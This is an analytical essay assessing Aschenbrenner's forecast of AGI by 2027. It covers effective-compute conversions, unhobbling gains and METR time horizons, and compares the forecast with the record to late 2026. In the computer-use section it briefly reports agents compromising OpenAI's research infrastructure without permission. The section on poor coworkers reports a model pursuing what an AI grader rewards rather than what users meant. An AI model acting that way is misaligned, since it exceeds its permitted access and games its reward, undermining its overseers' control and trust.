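*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. The researchers sorted improvements into those that help at every scale and those that need a lot of compute to be useful. Three that help at every scale (LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention) gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. Josephson puts the gain from the transformer, which is in the second group, at 10x to 50x in large models. He estimates that the second group accounts for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The researchers based their classification partly on earlier papers, and they didn't test any post-training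 techniques.

Gundlach and colleagues show how a gain can grow without any new invention. In their experiments, the reducible part of the loss fell with compute as C^−0.093 for a modern transformer and C^−0.067 for an LSTM. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM would need compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

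They extrapolated this to the compute of notable models in 2023 and combined it with other improvements, for a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20x. The switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training text account for 88% of the 3,360x gain, measured in OOMs.

The extrapolation is long, from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters to an estimate for 2023 at about 10²² FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to about 36,000x. Even the low end of that range is far above 20x.

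This affects the sum of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency as well as the sum of unhobbling gains. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer with ten times more compute. Effective compute rises by 1 OOM relative to earlier transformers but by 1.39 OOMs relative to LSTMs, although the algorithm is the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern models would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

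Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster has to use the same reference throughout. The trend Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023 includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are both transformers, so applying the whole trend to the years between or after them may attribute gains from that switch to newer methods. If growth in compute slowed, the efficiency gains that depend on it would slow as well.

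Even improvements that look constant may vary with compute. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, as a constant gain of up to 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies, one with an estimate of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other with 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Forethought also cites evidence of the opposite pattern for filtering training text, which seems to help small training runs and may hurt very large ones.

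It is less certain whether post-training gains grow or shrink with scale. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably works better at larger scales, because reinforcement learning can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds. But it knows of no study that gives the gain as a function of compute. Fine-tuning may sometimes help less at larger scales. Lifland and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does. Forecasters therefore have little basis for deciding whether a gain from one generation of models will grow, shrink or stay the same in the next.

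### The case for a single scale

One objection is that unhobbling gains shouldn't be measured in compute at all. Byrnes puts chat tuning, reasoning and tools among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

But forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give each source of progress, and a shared unit allows a rough comparison. If better initial training brings gains of 3x a year, two years of it bring 9x, about as much as the first reasoning models gained on tests that suited them. Either number could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but it would still be fair to conclude that reasoning training mattered on those tests. Hernandez and Brown similarly argue for combining hardware and algorithms because both had brought large gains, so a model of progress that left one out would miss a lot. Lifland and colleagues also see some value in compute-equivalent gains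 for small changes, where the comparison doesn't require a long extrapolation.

A number in OOMs is also easier to check than a claim that the gains were huge. With a constant of 0.6, the techniques that Lifland and colleagues list add up to 4.7 OOMs by late 2023, or about 45,000x. If GPT-3 could have used them all, it would have matched a plain model of the same design trained with about 10²⁸ FLOP, hundreds of times GPT-4's compute. Even after allowing 1 to 2 OOMs for GPT-4's better training methods, the improved GPT-3 would still be ahead of GPT-4's base model. That is very hard to believe, so either the estimates of the individual gains are too high for an average task or the techniques overlap more than a constant of 0.6 allows.

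## How much the 2027 forecast depends on the conversions

Aschenbrenner claims that by the end of 2027, models will have improved by as much again as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that an AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job. He bases the first claim on base effective compute, so it doesn't strictly need a compute figure for unhobbling. The second also depends on models changing from chatbots to agents.

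He separated scaling from unhobbling in much the same way in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released the same day as the essays. He said "scaling alone" would bring the second jump by 2027 or 2028, and unhobbling would then make the models look more like remote workers than chatbots. In *Situational Awareness*, he admits that unhobbling may not get that far, which would leave us with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". An expert chatbot might answer any question a researcher asked, but a person would still have to plan the experiments, run them and notice when something went wrong.

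### Adding unhobbling to the total

The table shows how much converting unhobbling into OOMs could change the claim about a second jump. It adds 0 to 3 OOMs for unhobbling to each base total in Aschenbrenner's range and compares the result with the 4.5 to 6 OOMs of base effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The sums are this reference's, not his.

| Base total, GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Unhobbling worth 0 | Worth 1 OOM | Worth 2 OOMs | Worth 3 OOMs |
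|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 3 (short) | 4 (short) | 5 (match) | 6 (match) |
| 4 OOMs | 4 (short) | 5 (match) | 6 (match) | 7 (larger) |
| 5 OOMs | 5 (match) | 6 (match) | 7 (larger) | 8 (larger) |
| 6 OOMs | 6 (match) | 7 (larger) | 8 (larger) | 9 (larger) |

Aschenbrenner's best guess for the base total is 5 OOMs, and his stated trends add up to 4 over four years. The first reasoning models gained about 1 OOM on tests that suited them, and Davidson and colleagues put good post-training techniques at 1 or 2. The last column is Aschenbrenner's hypothetical value for much longer thinking. He gave Patel a figure of almost 3.5 OOMs for the same thing, so he clearly didn't treat the value as precise.

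With a base total of 5 OOMs, the coming jump reaches the bottom of the earlier jump's range without unhobbling. With a total of 4, unhobbling has to add at least 0.5 OOMs, or about 3x, and with a total of 3 it has to add at least 1.5, or about 30x. Reaching the top of the range would take 1 OOM of unhobbling on a base of 5, and 2 on a base of 4.

At the stated rate of 1 OOM a year, each OOM of shortfall adds a year's delay. A developer who had gained 4 OOMs by the end of 2027, none of them from unhobbling, would match the earlier jump between mid-2028 and the end of 2029.

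All of these totals assume that an OOM brings as much improvement after GPT-4 as it did before. Aschenbrenner gives the main reason it might not, which is that developers are running out of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, has only about 30 trillion left after simple deduplication. If developers increase parameters and text equally, one more OOM of physical compute than Llama 3 used takes about 3.2 times as much text, or 47 trillion tokens. They can repeat text, but Aschenbrenner cites research in which the benefit disappeared quickly after 16 passes.

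He expects AI companies to solve this with synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning. He also told Patel that teaching models to think for longer was "very related" to the shortage of data. The base total and the unhobbling gain may therefore depend on the same research. If that research had failed, each OOM of base compute would have brought less improvement and unhobbling would have stalled too. A forecaster who credits the research with keeping the base trend going, and then adds 2 or 3 OOMs for better reasoning, may be counting some of the same progress twice.

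### Counting unhobbling before GPT-4 as well

The table overstates the coming jump relative to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because it counts unhobbling only after GPT-4. Developers had already done a lot of unhobbling by then. Aschenbrenner's summary of the earlier jump lists "major 'unhobbling' gains" on top of the 4.5 to 6 OOMs. In the interview, he called chat tuning in that period "a huge win" and compared it to making the model 100 times larger.

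Aschenbrenner doesn't add unhobbling gains to his totals for the years before or after GPT-4, so his published totals at least treat the two periods alike. Readers are less careful. For example, Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes the method as half an OOM a year from compute, another half from algorithms, and unhobbling gains that "add more". Anyone who adds unhobbling gains for the years after GPT-4 also needs to add them for the years before.

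Suppose that, in line with the stated trends, the earlier jump took 5 OOMs of base effective compute and the coming one takes 4. Suppose also that chat tuning was worth 2 OOMs, taking the 100x figure at face value, and that the change to agents will be worth another 2.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Base effective compute | 5 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| Unhobbling | 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
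| Total if unhobbling counts only after GPT-4 | 5 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| Total if unhobbling counts in both periods | 7 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

Counting unhobbling only after GPT-4 makes the coming jump look ten times larger than the last one, while counting it in both periods makes it look ten times smaller. Equal amounts of unhobbling in the two periods cancel out, so the comparison depends on how much more unhobbling is worth after GPT-4 than before. In this example, it would have to be worth at least 1 OOM more for the coming jump to match the earlier one.

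How the gains in the two periods compare depends on the measure. On maths tests, chat tuning probably added little, but chain of thought was already in wide use by 2022, and Aschenbrenner values it at over 10x. The first reasoning models gained about the same amount, so the two periods' gains on maths are roughly equal unless later reasoning models have gained much more. If the measure is usefulness, chat tuning counts as 100x, but the value of agents is unknown because there is no baseline to compare them with.

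The label "smart high-schooler" creates a related risk of double counting. Aschenbrenner concedes that such a student can do some tasks that GPT-4 can't, but he attributes most of these failures to hobbling and says that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". He is therefore rating GPT-4 partly on abilities it could not yet use. When developers later release those abilities, they bring GPT-4 up to the level he had already given it, so a forecaster who adds the gain to the next jump counts it twice.

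### An agent that works or doesn't

Giving unhobbling a value in OOMs implies that other gains could replace it, so a developer who lacked 2 OOMs of unhobbling could reach the same capability by training with 100 times more compute. The remark about expert chatbots suggests that extra compute wouldn't be enough, because a model that can't carry a project through isn't a researcher, however much it knows. On that view, every total in the sensitivity table, even 9, describes an expert chatbot until models can work as agents.

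A modest improvement can decide whether an agent works. Suppose a research project takes 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the project 37% of the time. If further training teaches it to correct nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it finishes the project 90% of the time.

On a test of one-step questions, the same training would raise the score by less than a point. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from that test could easily be near 1x, or zero OOMs, even though the training made the agent usable. One could calculate the gain from projects instead, but if models without the training hardly ever finish one, the scaling curve is too flat to give a meaningful figure.

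Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, uses the same kind of reasoning against Aschenbrenner. He argues that an AI researcher that even occasionally made things up, and then built on them, would soon be useless. He doesn't think unhobbling fixes this, because internet access doesn't teach a model which sources to trust, and chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each one correctly. This is a good objection to relying on tools and prompts, but it is weaker against training a model to notice its own errors, which Aschenbrenner also proposes.

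Aschenbrenner told Patel that there were two ways to get an agent. Developers could unhobble the model by teaching it to plan and correct itself, or they could keep scaling until it rarely made mistakes, which he called the brute-force way. Enough base compute might therefore produce a working agent without the special training. But he didn't estimate how much compute it would take to cut the error rate tenfold, and without that estimate it isn't possible to predict when scaling alone would produce an agent.

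*Situational Awareness* also suggests that something close to a remote worker might need a base model "possibly not even that much better" than GPT-4. If so, whether the base total reaches 4 OOMs or 5 matters much less for that kind of work, and the forecast depends mostly on the part that has no number.

He does give unhobbling a timetable. When Patel asked how long it would take to work out how models could learn and reason in this way, he answered "between six months and three years". Counting from June 2024, that is between December 2024 and June 2027. The later date is only six months before the end of 2027.

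In the next chapter of his series, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he leaves more room for delay because the last 10% of an AI researcher's job could be especially hard to automate. In that case, the models of 2026 or 2027 would be prototypes, and full automation would take "another year or two for some final unhobbling", along with a somewhat better model and faster running speeds. In his slower schedule, AI does over 90% of the job in 2027 or 2028, and progress reaches ten times its current pace in 2028 or 2029. By his account, unhobbling alone could therefore delay full automation by a year or two, even if base compute grew on schedule.

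### From OOMs to a job

Even if the base total is right and the agent works, the forecast still needs a reason to think that a model 5 OOMs beyond GPT-4 is good enough to be an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner relies on the comparison with a growing child for this.

The comparison has only three points: GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 as a high-school student. He puts GPT-3 about 2 OOMs beyond GPT-2, and GPT-4 2.5 to 4 OOMs beyond GPT-3. He then extends the line by another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He jokes that AI is growing up about three times as fast as a child. It went from about age 5 to 17 in four years, so another four would take it to 29, old enough for a PhD.

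But school stages aren't a unit of measurement. Getting from a good student to a good researcher might take fewer OOMs than getting from a preschooler to a good student, or many more, and we can't tell which from three labels. Aschenbrenner himself calls the comparison "highly imperfect" and says that extrapolating from OOMs to abilities is rough and qualitative.

His better evidence is that performance on many tests improves predictably. He points to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which showed a steady trend on coding problems over 6 OOMs of compute, and says that one can usually find such a trend by choosing "the right log-log graph". The results of Lourie and colleagues make that claim doubtful. Even if it is true, a smooth curve that predicts how many coding problems a larger model will solve doesn't show what score a model needs before it can replace the person who decides what to code.

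Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about deep learning, objected to this step in *AGI by 2027?* (2024). Aschenbrenner's main chart has effective compute on one vertical axis and human levels of ability on the other, and Marcus says that this double axis "presupposes its own conclusion". He is right about the connection between the two axes, because someone had to choose how many OOMs up to write "AI researcher" without a measurement to base it on. He goes too far when he also calls the effective-compute figures arbitrary, since there is published evidence for both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, even if the error bars are wide.

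Marcus also denies that GPT-4 matched a smart high-school student. He says it did some things better, some worse, and very few reliably. Several of his examples, such as working as a lifeguard or in a restaurant, have little to do with a job done entirely on computers. A much more relevant example is that smart students enter science fairs with original ideas and design whole computer systems alone. Marcus knew of no case of GPT-4 doing either. If GPT-4's research ability was lower than the "smart high-school student" label suggests, a second jump of the same size would also end lower.

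Kannegieter makes a similar objection to putting people and models on one scale. He points out that a typical student can't write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Some of his other evidence is out of date. He took a best score of 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, as a sign that models can't reason, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. His objection to the single scale still holds, because a puzzle score doesn't measure how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

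In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calls the job of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward": read the literature, think of ideas, run experiments, interpret the results and repeat. He notes that some of the biggest breakthroughs were very simple, such as adding a layer's input to its output or fixing a mistake in earlier work on scaling.

A change that takes one line of code may still be very hard to find among thousands of others that don't help. Aschenbrenner gives good evidence for this in the same chapter. He describes an intern at an AI company who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher who said he could already predict the results. He quotes the researcher Jason Wei, who thinks that people with the intuition to get a large experiment right first time are 10 to 100 times as productive as others. And he imagines automated research as 100 million copies of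 Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most admired researchers. If judgement makes that much difference, a model could carry out every step on the list and still be a poor researcher. Aschenbrenner thinks developers could train this intuition into models by having them predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. That may well work, but it is one more improvement that the count of OOMs doesn't include.

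### If nobody knows how many OOMs it takes

The best defence of the forecast is that Aschenbrenner didn't need to show that 5 OOMs would be enough, because his headline claim is only that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He says the error bars are large and lists ways progress could stall. He also kept unhobbling out of the total, so the weak conversions can't have inflated it.

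An addendum to *Situational Awareness* makes this defence more specific by arguing that our uncertainty about what AGI requires should be spread over OOMs, not over years. Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on a single decade, but this argument changed his mind. Moore's law brought 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its best, and he expects more than 10 this decade. Even someone with no idea where the threshold is should therefore think there is a good chance of crossing it soon.

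Aschenbrenner doesn't put a probability on 2027 or say how the uncertainty should be spread. The next table shows what his argument implies if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within some distance beyond GPT-4. It gives the chance of having crossed the threshold by the end of 2027 for two such distances, both invented for illustration.

| Gain by the end of 2027 | Threshold within 15 OOMs of GPT-4 | Threshold within 30 OOMs |
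|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs (stated trends) | 27% | 13% |
| 5 OOMs (best guess) | 33% | 17% |
| 7 OOMs (best guess plus 2 for unhobbling) | 47% | 23% |

On this reading, adding 2 OOMs for unhobbling raises the probability by 7 to 13 points. Doubling the assumed distance to the threshold halves every figure, so that unsupported assumption matters more than the conversion. If a working agent is a separate condition, forecasters also have to multiply the result by the probability of getting one. A forecaster who gave the agent an even chance would cut 33% to 17%, and could not use any estimate of effective compute to check whether even odds were right.

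All of these figures are compatible with "plausible", but they are harder to reconcile with more definite sentences in the same essay, such as "We are on course for AGI by 2027", or with the claim that the forecast needs only the extrapolation of straight lines. Kannegieter complains that such definite claims obscure the essay's caveats, and the complaint is fair on this step. The straight lines are for compute and algorithmic efficiency, and neither shows the point at which AI could do a researcher's job.

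Other people have mostly not filled the gap. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Zvi roughly accepts that straight lines on graphs lead to AGI, because he wanted to discuss the parts of the interview about its consequences. Kannegieter cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating work like their own by 2060. They were no better placed than Aschenbrenner to say how many OOMs it would take, so the difference of more than 30 years between their date and his mostly shows how little the evidence constrained anyone's answer.

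The addendum's weaker claim, that AGI will most likely come this decade or soon after, tolerates much larger errors in the conversions than the 2027 forecast does. If the conversions overstated the gains by 2 OOMs, the trend of 1 OOM a year would make up the difference by the end of 2029, which is too late for the 2027 forecast but within the decade. Aschenbrenner's best guess in the interview was that AGI would come with the generation of 10-gigawatt training clusters, which he expected in 2028.

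## The forecast compared with the record to late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so at the end of November 2026 it had 13 months left. Some parts of it can already be checked, and physical compute is the easiest to measure.

### Physical compute

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so training compute grew 25x, or 1.4 OOMs, in the 28 months between the two releases. That is 0.6 OOMs a year, slightly above the 0.5 in *Situational Awareness*. Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the rate is just under 0.5. If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, by the end of 2027 they will be about 3 OOMs above GPT-4, the top of Aschenbrenner's range.

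The best models generally did not come from the largest training runs. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times its training compute. Aschenbrenner's trend would have put them at about 18 times by then. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. Even Grok 4 is a doubtful case for a forecast about base models, because if half of its compute went into reinforcement learning, as xAI's launch chart suggested, its base model used only 1.1 OOMs more than GPT-4.

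The public record of training compute for 2026 is mostly blank. In July 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the model trained with the most compute, a year after its release. At 5x growth a year, someone should have trained a model with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, and perhaps someone did. Epoch AI had expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5, but there seems to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or the year's other closed frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the largest developers use, but not how much went into any one model.

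When developers disclosed too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are sensible for compiling a list of large models, but using them to test this forecast would be circular, because a model that scored well due to better reasoning training would appear in the data as a model with more compute.

### Onboarding, long thinking and computer use

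Aschenbrenner named three things that would turn a chatbot into a coworker: learning a company's context, thinking for much longer, and using a computer as a person does. The most detailed evidence on all three comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November follow-up with the same title. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. The table combines figures from the follow-up with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report on the Russian site iXBT.

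| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

The 72% figure comes closest to measuring onboarding. Many of those questions presumably concern OpenAI's private systems, so a new hire couldn't answer them on the first day. OpenAI also reported fewer posts in one of its main internal support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. This is progress on the problem Aschenbrenner described, but it doesn't show that an agent gets to know a company over a month as an employee would. An agent that searches the code afresh for every question could do just as well on this measure without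 knowing why a team gave up on an idea last spring.

For long thinking, the relevant figure is the success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which OpenAI puts at 13% in March and 35% in October. In the six months to July, over half of the successes on tasks of this length needed a person to step in at least once. Aschenbrenner hoped for agents that would work on their own for weeks and return a finished project. The rise in the success rate may be somewhat overstated or understated, because researchers may hand over different tasks as the models improve.

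The evidence is weakest for computer use. Monitoring and launching training runs both require an agent to operate real systems, and the gap between 79% for monitoring and 35% for launching suggests that agents are much better at watching systems than at acting on them. But coding agents can do a great deal through commands and code, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined a worker that joins video calls, answers email and uses whatever programs its colleagues use. None of OpenAI's categories tests this kind of general computer use. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which shows that agents can find their way around a computer system without permission.

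A system with all three ingredients could still be a poor coworker. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes OpenAI's newest model as highly intelligent but very bad at working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not match what the user meant. This is one reviewer's reading of his own tests and other people's complaints, but the behavior he describes is close to what Aschenbrenner worried about, an expert chatbot that can't be left to work on a project unsupervised.

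### From minutes to hours

METR's time horizon puts the whole improvement into one number. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits an S-curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The table uses METR's values, most of them as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

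| Model | Release or test | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and it was running out of such tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected its model of the data, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 had been 14.5 hours.

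The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than their absolute level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

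METR tests finished systems, with their tuning, reasoning and tools, so its time horizons include the gains from unhobbling without a separate estimate of their size. This allows a comparison that OOMs of effective compute could not. METR originally estimated horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 5 minutes for GPT-4, an increase of 150x. The increase from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview is about 270x. On this measure, the second jump was complete by the spring of 2026, more than a year and a half earlier than forecast.

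That conclusion assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. GPT-4's horizon falls inside the range, so part of the later gain required little increase in difficulty. Excluding the range, the earlier jump is 60x (2 seconds to 2 minutes) and the later one is 32x (30 minutes to 16 hours). Given the interval for Mythos Preview, the later jump could be anywhere from 17x to 110x. The two jumps could well be equal, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but METR's data can't show it.

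Time horizon and effective compute are different quantities, though both grow by multiples. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at an hour, 17 times GPT-4's, although the model took less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Counting that 17x as 1.2 OOMs of effective compute would be wrong. If a model's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, as in the example of the 100-step research project, the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing grows from 69 to 693. This makes its horizon ten times as long, but doesn't show how much compute would be needed to reach the same reliability.

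### Benchmark hours and working hours

The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliable work, and that a software engineer's real job may involve projects of months or years. His objection applies directly to this forecast, because an employer would soon lose patience with a researcher who failed half of all two-day assignments and didn't know which ones.

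METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few penalize a mistake. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a system that could not do tidy tasks would be unlikely to manage untidy ones. But the differences do limit what we can infer from a 16-hour horizon.

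In OpenAI's internal data for October, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on real research tasks was roughly two or three hours. That is several times shorter than METR's figure for Mythos Preview, an older model. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI estimates both the human time and the success rate, and counts only what agents did on their own. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is also widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but the tasks were work that somebody needed done.

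METR itself has been trying to close the gap. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

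### How much of a researcher's job

Designing an evaluation is part of an AI researcher's job, and Aschenbrenner's target is an AI that can do all of it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

The dates vary widely with the curve used to extrapolate the share. If the share grows by 25 points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve that passed 1% in February and 26% in August, it reaches 92% by February 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. That would meet Aschenbrenner's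 deadline almost to the month, while OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is three months after it.

OpenAI also says that in September it reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours only because the intern works under human direction, and the human can step in when it goes wrong.

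The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to the company's internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Zvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more.

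Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also said that 1.9x could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

A doubling is a large effect, but much smaller than the tenfold speedup from automated researchers in the essay series. Staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model. If both numbers were right, most of the individual productivity gain would be lost before it reached the finished model. METR treats the 12x figure as very weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as assistants.

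Independent tests point the same way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate.

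The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test that comes closer to the essay's units. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. A 1.5% gain is 0.006 OOMs, and METR estimates that people would achieve it for under $4,000. The volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and newer models might do better. Still, this gain from AI working alone on algorithmic efficiency is far below half an OOM a year.

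At OpenAI, people still supply most of the ideas. iXBT reports that post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in initial training had developed some solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. That last answer matters most because the other evidence shows that AI is worst at choosing what to try.

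### Scaling or unhobbling

Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid the conversion problem because they score finished systems, so a small model with excellent reasoning training can rank beside a large one with little. But neither measure shows why a system improved, since a bigger base model, a better scaffold and a month of extra reinforcement learning would all raise the score in the same way. Epoch AI puts frontier progress on its index at 14 points a year since late 2024, and the rate on OpenAI's internal version is 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

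Marcus is right that METR's graph can't show what caused the recent progress. He credits much of it to code interpreters, verification and harnesses (another word for scaffolds), and less of it to scaling, but this explanation is only partly convincing. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its general-purpose scaffolds, so the commercial harnesses are unlikely to explain the trend. Basic tools may still matter a lot, since every scaffold in that test had them, and training models to use them may matter a lot too.

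Another possible explanation is that horizons grew quickly because of a one-off expansion of reasoning training. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that followed METR's January update, put growth in horizons at about 10x a year, up from 3x before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than the total. A clear slowdown would have supported this explanation, but none had appeared in the index figures by November 2026. The forecast period runs through 2027.

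Based on its work at Anthropic, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still account for much of the progress that was happening anyway, and the finding doesn't show how much of the rest came from better base models, better reasoning training or better agents.

The essay's division between unhobbling and algorithmic efficiency as separate contributions to progress may even have stopped making sense. Suppose a well-equipped agent helps engineers find a training method that is three times as efficient. A forecaster would record 0.5 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency, although nobody would have found the method that year without the agent. If METR is right that AI use caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, some of unhobbling's contribution in 2026 will show up in the growth of base effective compute.

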